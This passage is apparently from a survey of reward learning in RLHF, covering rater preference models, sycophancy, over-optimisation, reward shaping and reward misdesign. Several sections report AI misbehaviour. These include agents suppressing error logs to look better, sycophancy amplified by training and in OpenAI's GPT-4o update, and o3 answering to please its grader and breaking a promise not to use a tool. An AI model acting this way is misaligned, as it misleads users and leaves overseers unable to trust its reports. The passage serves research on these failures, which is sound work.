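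With about 90 choices or fewer, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned under the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, rewards from both models always did. But the researchers had collected extra comparisons purely to help the partial-return model, and without them its rewards led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that raters can recognise the best course of action. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which raters only need to understand what the policy they are judging would do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) suggest that choices also depend on what raters think the agent can do. For example, an owner may like a clip of the robot lifting six plates at once only if she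 believes it can hold them.

### When the learner mistakes advantage for reward

Suppose raters judge by regret, but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. In the two-clip example, the learner can fit a 98% preference only by giving each step towards the goal 2 points more than each step away. Rewards of 0 and −2 would fit this preference, and these are the advantages of the two actions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, a learner that makes this assumption estimates advantages and then treats them as rewards.

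The mistake can be harmless. If the best action in every state gets a reward of exactly 0, an agent that maximises its total reward behaves the same way as one that always takes the action with the highest advantage. The agent may learn faster than it would from the true rewards, because its immediate reward already shows which action is best.

The choices don't fix the zero point of the rewards. When all clips have the same length, rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 explain the choices just as well as 0 and −2. Under the first pair, a step forward and a step back earn 1 point in total, so the robot does best by going back and forth forever. This is a positive circuit like those that come from generous praise. Shifting the rewards down can instead make an agent end a task that it should continue.

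In 1,080 simulated runs, with choices generated by the regret model, Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximised the total of the learned advantages with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the loop with the highest total had a positive or negative total, and whether the task was one that should end. They reduced the problem by extending clips past the end of the task, where the agent stays put and receives a reward of 0, but this only partly corrected the zero point.

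Language models mostly avoid this problem because developers usually treat an answer as one complete action and ignore what follows. The highest-scoring answer is then the right one to give, whether the score is a reward or an advantage. To add up scores over a whole conversation, developers would have to decide which it is.

### Teaching raters to fit the model

If raters don't choose as the learner assumes, one can change the assumption or change how raters choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with the delivery van. They tested three interventions:

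- **Showing the quantities:** each clip came with its partial return or its regret, but nobody told participants to use the number.
- **Training:** participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with corrections.
- **Rewording the question:** instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

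The table gives the share of choices that matched each model, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
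| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the quantities had a large effect, but it requires knowing the true rewards, and a developer who knew those wouldn't need raters. Training is more practical, but the trained groups were also asked a new question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the wording.

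Training in regret did not carry over to a new game set in space. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement because the control group already matched the regret model 73% of the time. Rewording the question worked only for partial return. In a version of the van game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage choices based on change in expected return. The wording had no significant effect on how often people chose that way, but it moved choices towards regret.

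Better-matching choices usually led to better learned rewards. The clear exception was training people in partial return, which made the learned rewards worse, probably because too few clips ended early enough to fix the zero point. Outside the first experiment, the significance tests are also weaker than they look, because they treat several hundred choices from only nine or ten people per group as separate data points. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment, mostly or entirely for failing checks of attention and understanding.

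One objection is that this trains people to suit the algorithm. A rater who has learned to ignore where a clip ends may stop reporting something that matters to her. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their interventions change how people express their values, not the values themselves. All their participants had learned the same rewards. If an intervention had only taught people those rewards better, their choices should have fitted both preference models better, but that did not happen.

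The reply is convincing for an experiment in which the researchers supplied the values, but less so when raters judge by their own values, because nobody can check that those stayed the same. The rule that raters learn also matters. People trained in regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for people trained in partial return. Training in regret may therefore help people say what they already think, while people trained in partial return have to apply a rule they often disagree with.

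### When raters disagree with one another

So far, the rater has been one person with one set of values. In practice, developers pool choices from many people and fit a single reward function to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the learner's data, including who the rater is, which instructions they had and any passing influence on their judgement. In one example, a chatbot advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The data doesn't show who made each choice, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, although they matter a great deal to the low-income minority.

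It would be natural to think that the majority simply wins, but it doesn't always. Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. If the learner sees every pair equally often, the average shares of comparisons won are:

- **A:** (51% + 51%) / 2 = 51%
- **B:** (49% + 100%) / 2 = 74.5%
- **C:** (49% + 0%) / 2 = 24.5%

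Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula ranks the answers by this average, a voting rule called the Borda count. B therefore gets the highest reward. With β = 1, the best fit puts B about 0.7 points above A and C about 0.8 below A. Under these scores, B should beat A 67% of the time, but the true figure is 49%. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the best fit spreads the error across them, and the predictions for the other two pairs are also off by about 18 points. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when the pooled choices fit the formula, the answer with the highest reward also wins a majority against each of the others.

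B might still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 49% of raters rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring compromises over answers with narrow majority support. But without C in the comparisons, A would win by 51% to 49%, so a developer can change the winner by adding an answer that nobody ranks first. Raters can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% who rank A first claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 49% and A would win.

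The compromise can also be worse for people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case in which one option is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, for an average of 6. A second is worth 3 points to most people and averages 2.8, and a third is worth 2 to everyone. The first option has the highest average, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the second has the highest Borda count and so gets the highest reward.

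Changing the procedure can change this result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites one proof that the majority's choice wins if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and another that reweighting the loss can also make it win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or were applying different standards. They tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, with no labels showing which is which. They also checked how the reward models scored answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. One of the new models did so for 13.4% when it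 scored each answer by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

The method can reveal disagreement, but it can't measure how strongly each side prefers its choice. Suppose half the raters gain 3 points from B compared with A and the other half lose 1, so B is better on average. If half gain 1 point and the other half lose 3, A is better on average. The choices split 50/50 in both cases, so no algorithm can distinguish the two cases from comparisons alone.

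## What do raters reward besides quality, and how does training magnify it?

Even a learner with the right preference model can recover only what influenced the rater's choices. Raters judge what they can see, and they respond to an answer's layout and whether it agrees with them, as well as to whether it is right. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever their choices favour, so a slight preference among raters can become the agent's usual behaviour.

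### Judging from a partial view

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand that won its raters' approval by only appearing to grasp an object, because the raters saw a flat image. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of this kind of failure. The agent acts on the full state of the world, while the rater sees only part of it and fills in the rest with a belief about what probably happened. She then compares runs by the return she expects under that belief. Standard learning methods assume that she saw everything, so the agent's training signal becomes how good each run looks to her, called the apparent return.

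In their example, an agent installs software and its owner judges it by the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success shows up in the log and is worth 6 points. A failure is worth −5 if the error message is visible and −9 if the agent has suppressed it, because the owner then discovers the failure later and has to work out what went wrong. Doing nothing is worth 0. The best policy is to install the program with error messages on, which is worth (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5 points on average. Suppressing the messages is worth (6 − 9) / 2 = −1.5.

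But an empty log can mean either that the agent suppressed a failure or that it never tried. If the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, she values the log at 0.2 × (−9) = −1.8. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth (6 − 1.8) / 2 = 2.1 points, and the agent learns to do it. Honest logging would look better only if she put the chance above 56%. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to the owner than the truly best policy does, and she overestimates it by more. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive.

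A suspicious owner causes the opposite problem. Suppose the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and the agent can add a long progress report that takes time the owner values at 2 points. She believes that silence means success only half the time, so a silent success worth 6 looks worth 3 to her. A reported success is worth only 4, but she sees its full value. The agent therefore learns to write long reports, although the owner would be better off without them. This is called overjustification, in which the rater underestimates the agent less than before but the true return falls.

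Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these failures must occur whenever no policy both looks best and is best, provided the same events always produce the same observations. They also tested a learner that takes the rater's belief into account. It found the best policy in three of four simulated cases, though they attributed one of the three to luck, while the standard method found it in none. The new learner was also given the rater's exact belief, which no real system has. In the case where it failed, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could show how much the owner minded the suppression.

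### Length, layout, confidence and agreement

Raters of language models usually see the whole answer but may not have time to check it, so they rely partly on how it reads. Agreement sways them, as do length and an expert tone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes at the expense of accuracy.

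*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares people with reward models trained on human choices. The study used a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. It collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and ran four reward models on the same kind of pairs. The models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. The models strongly preferred lists, but so did people, and their choices differed in only about 15% of those cases. Across all five features, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to prefer it (+0.36).

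The training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) analysed two other preference datasets and found that clear, distinct sections helped predict the preferred answer in one, while greater length and detail did so in the other. Raters may have chosen such answers because they were also more complete. But a reward model that learns to reward the layout will still reward it when someone adds it to an answer that is no better, as in the exaggerated rewrites.

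The reward models favoured agreement with the user about as much as people did. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The people in this experiment therefore showed no overall preference for sycophantic answers, but they were judging replies to somebody else's opinions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, as chatbot users do.

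Developers have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have created a bias against it instead. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. The correct solutions came in short and long versions, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but usually picked it when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage long answers, were more likely to prefer a wrong solution when the correct one was long.

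All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer began with the admission, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores rewards a language model for sounding certain, whether or not it is right. Recipients also responded to tone in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), accepting wrong statements 59% of the time when they were stated plainly and 34% when they were hedged.

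### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some ratings may not express a judgement at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task demands it. A constructed preference is formed on the spot and depends on what the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from the rating process, for instance when a rater misreads the task. A genuine preference reflects what the person values and should stay much the same over time and however the question is worded.

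One proposal for telling these apart is to test whether a rater is consistent when she sees the same item again later, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, when the options come in a different order, and across different items that involve the same value. These tests would miss some problems. For example, two raters can each be perfectly consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

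Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These shares apply only to inconsistent ratings, and they depend on a judgement about which topics people can have preferences about.

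In PluriHarms, a second dataset, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average, so this inconsistency was not just noise. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable answers lean towards permissiveness. Part of the effect may instead come from the top of the scale. A rater who gives nearly every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may also select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether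 the filter leads to better reward models.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone switches their preference. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They noticed 9% of the time, and some praised specific details of the rejected answer. A rater's explanation is therefore weak evidence of why she made her choice. We can infer less about the choices themselves, since the raters made them before the swap.

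### Raters who know that an AI is learning from them

People may also change their answers to influence the learner. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. The 213 participants each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did, but the two groups treated fairer offers alike. In a second experiment, people rejected more low offers even when only others would meet the AI.

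In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman and colleagues, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers. They rejected unfair offers, although accepting them would have earned the most money. Participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 risked at most 15 cents. Still, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same effect across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained the AI kept to their new behaviour when they played again, even though they knew that no AI would learn from them.

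Whether this counts as bias depends on the intended task. The data is distorted for a developer who wants to predict how people ordinarily respond to offers, but it may be better for one who wants to know how people think an AI should behave. None of these experiments had people compare two chatbot answers, so they don't show how large the effect is in RLHF.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

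Most of the human preferences described so far are modest, but optimisation can enlarge them a great deal. If training finds the exact optimum of the usual RLHF objective, in which τ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the result has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(predicted reward / τ)

Suppose the reward model adds a bonus b to any answer that opens with a compliment, and that answers with and without compliments are otherwise equally good. Quality then affects both groups alike and cancels out, which leaves

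new odds of a compliment = old odds × exp(b / τ)

With b = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148. If 1% of the reference policy's answers open with a compliment, the odds of a compliment are 1 to 99. Training raises the odds to 148 to 99, so about 60% of answers open with one. With τ = 0.2 the share would be 11%, and with τ = 0.05 it would be over 99%.

A bonus of 0.5 corresponds to a weak preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, raters with this preference choose the answer with the compliment 62% of the time. Maximising the reward makes compliments the norm, whereas copying the raters' choices would have made them only somewhat more common.

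Answers that differ in a real feature also differ in quality, and the reward model scores both. Shapira and colleagues proved that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the reference policy's answers, the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(reward / τ). When τ is large, and optimisation therefore weak, this depends on whether answers with the behaviour score higher on average. When τ is small, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the difference in averages. The starting frequency matters too, because training cannot amplify a behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

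The averages depend on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as how often. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs, raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, while in the tenth pair they choose the correction 99% of the time. On the log-odds scale that the reward model uses, the nine pairs add up to 3.6 in favour of agreement and the tenth counts 4.6 in favour of correction, so the reward favours correction on average even though most raters prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

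Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. Stronger optimisation therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, but it does amplify whichever behaviour the reward model favours. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

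Best-of-N also has a ceiling, which the exponential formula does not. If 1% of answers open with a compliment, the chance that at least one of 64 does is 47%, so selection can't raise the share above 47%, however large the bonus is.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Optimisation usually improves the answers at first, because the reward model scores many answers correctly. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are ordinary, with a true value and a reward-model score of 0. Another 9% are good, with a true value and a score of 1. The remaining 1% are flattering but wrong, with a true value of −1 and a score of 1.5. Reweighting the answers by exp(score / τ) gives the following results.

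| τ | Good answers | Flattering answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 21% | 4% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 11% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 41% | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 1.47 | −0.89 |

The score rises throughout the table, while the true value more than triples and then falls far below its starting point. This is over-optimisation, and a developer who watches only the score won't see it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the effect, and Wu cites their finding that the predicted reward eventually diverges from the true reward.

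Wu's own experiment shows an extreme case. He randomly reversed some of the choices in a preference dataset, trained reward models on the result and used each model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the unaltered choices then judged the picks. With half of the choices reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, yet the scores from the model that made them rose steadily as it chose from more answers. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 with unaltered data to 0.39 with half the choices reversed, even though the labels then contained nothing to learn. A reward model may therefore add a preference for length that its raters never expressed. The judge was itself a reward model, so it would have missed any bias it had learned from the original raters.

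### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Problems with the update were clear by 27 April, and the company began withdrawing it the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

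The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Because the changes were released together, it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed.

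The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the model did well on its general tests. Users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial and released the update. Such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get good ratings. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of accuracy would probably do well in such a trial.

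### Models that side with their grader

A sycophantic model has learned that certain kinds of answer score well. A more capable model could instead learn the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The grader can be a reward model or an automatic check, such as tests that a program must pass. In one trial, they asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

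Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a grader normally rewards what the developer wants, so a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave alike. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

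grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference rather than the users'. Other versions of the test used different coding habits, or replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied its method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

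The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. After a late version read documents teaching it that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents taught it the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the large difference came mostly from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that its good behaviour depended on what it thought would score well.

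To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. The measure usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations, which they attribute to weak training. They also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

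The o3 run relied heavily on automatic graders, and the versions tested had no safety training, so the results don't show how released models treat human raters. If a model applied the same strategy to people, it could exploit their taste for lists or confident wording as soon as it recognised that taste, without first learning by trial and error which features they reward.

### What careful reward modelling can correct

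Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced several biases in reward models by adding training examples. They took existing comparisons, exaggerated one feature in an answer and marked the exaggerated version as worse. After further training on these pairs, the models still disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models remained competitive on a general benchmark.

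Fein and colleagues corrected trained reward models without retraining them. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers before it computes a score. The researchers collected these lists for pairs of answers that differed in a single feature, such as an admission of doubt, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, p, that stands for the feature. They then removed that direction from every new answer's list, h:

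corrected h = h − (the component of h along p)

The method reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. After correction for hedging, the models preferred direct answers on questions they had got right and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. The method did not work well for sycophancy or a preference for particular language models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues suggest that these two biases are too entangled with other properties of an answer for a single direction to capture.

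For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derived the smallest penalty that keeps training from making agreement more common than it was in the reference policy:

penalty = τ × log(average of exp(reward / τ) over agreeing answers ÷ the same average over correcting answers)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. For a feature that earns a bonus of 0.5, like the compliments above, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the bonus. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar deduction reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The approach requires reliable detection of agreement during training, but agreement is often implicit, as when an answer includes only the facts that suit the user.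 A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

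## How do hand-written goals and rewards skew what is learned?

Designers can avoid the tastes of raters by writing the reward function themselves, but this introduces other errors. If the owner of the table-clearing robot gives it a point for every dish that leaves the table, it can earn points by pushing dishes onto the floor, because the written reward differs from the intended task. Suppose she then rewards only dishes that reach the dishwasher, which is what she wants, but the dishwasher stands to the left of the sink throughout training. The robot may learn to put dishes to the left of the sink, and keep doing so after she moves the dishwasher. If she gives the robot a list of goals to practise, one for each kind of dish, and forgets the tablecloth, the robot can master the list without learning to fold it.

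The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term goal misspecification for a written goal that is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one, and goal misgeneralisation for a wrong general lesson drawn from training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two by how well the agent scores on the reward that trained it. The score is high if the agent is exploiting a misspecified reward, but low if the agent has a misgeneralised goal and its surroundings have changed.

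### A bicycle that circles its starting point

Reward shaping means adding smaller rewards on the way to a distant goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm used it to train a simulated bicycle rider, which learned faster when rewarded for heading in the right direction. At first they did not punish the rider for moving away from the goal, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point.

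Suppose, for example, that the bonus is 1 point per metre of progress and the goal is a kilometre away. A direct ride earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres back without penalty, so each lap earns 60 points and 17 laps earn more than arriving. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, so the agent could keep this up. This is a positive circuit, like those that trainers create with generous praise.

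Deducting a point for every metre lost would bring the total for a lap to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

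γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, these additions contribute the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

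With γ = 1, the additions around any loop sum to zero because the agent returns to the potential it started from. With a lower γ, the additions in the two halves of a loop can differ in size, but discounting makes up the difference. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a plate has a potential of 0 on the table and 2 in the robot's gripper. Picking it up earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Putting it back one step later earns 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2, which is discounted to 0.9 × −2 = −1.8, so the robot gains nothing by doing both.

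Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition of a different form will change the best policy in some task. Their guarantee doesn't cover learning speed, which a badly chosen potential can reduce. Adding a potential-based reward also preserves the best policy for the original reward even if that reward was wrong.

### How many crashes a driving reward allows

Published reward functions often depart from this advice. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, mostly in simulation. At least 13 rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The researchers studied ten of the papers closely, mostly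 by writing to their authors. Eight of the ten used shaping, but none of these eight separated the extra rewards from the true ones or discussed whether the extra rewards would change which policy was best.

For nine of the ten papers, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total.

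A further check applies to reward functions that get this comparison right. It looks for the success rate, p, at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

total for staying parked = p × total for a successful trip + (1 − p) × total for a crash

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre and deducts 100 for a crash, and the trip is 10 kilometres long. A successful trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns 50 − 100 = −50, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of success is 1/3, or one successful trip for every two crashes. The car then covers 20 kilometres for two crashes, so driving earns more than parking on average if the car goes more than 10 kilometres between crashes. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 10 million points.

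None of the nine reward functions required a car to be safer than a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest made driving worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. The comparison is rough, but its limitations are small relative to a factor of 2,000. The estimate for drunk teenagers combines two separate statistics, the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

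Knox and colleagues suggest two alternatives to permanently lenient penalties. One defence of such penalties is that a harsh one would teach a car that is just starting to learn never to move. To avoid this, the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the true reward stays the same and any leniency is temporary. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that research on self-driving cars gave too little attention to reward design.

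### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained an agent, looked at what it did and adjusted the function's numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed also used trial and error, and studied its consequences.

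The study used a small simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents fed themselves during training. When they changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (rank correlation 0.07). With one reward function, agents were fed on about 24% of steps when γ was 0.8, but only 3% when it was 0.99.

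Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects. One reward function produced an average of 232,055 fed steps out of a million with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. A reward function that worked well in one project may therefore fail in the next, and a comparison between two algorithms will tend to favour the one the reward was tuned for.

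The researchers then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this task. All of them had used or studied reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each fed step, yet 97% of participants added something to it. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions had a best policy that did the task properly. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, and Booth and colleagues conclude that the other 53% of the experts failed to specify the task.

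They also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their reward function, meaning that they had tried and rejected one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure may be too high, because a difference of 20,000 fed steps in a million was enough to count, and averages over ten runs can shift by more than that by chance, as the rerun with DDQN shows.

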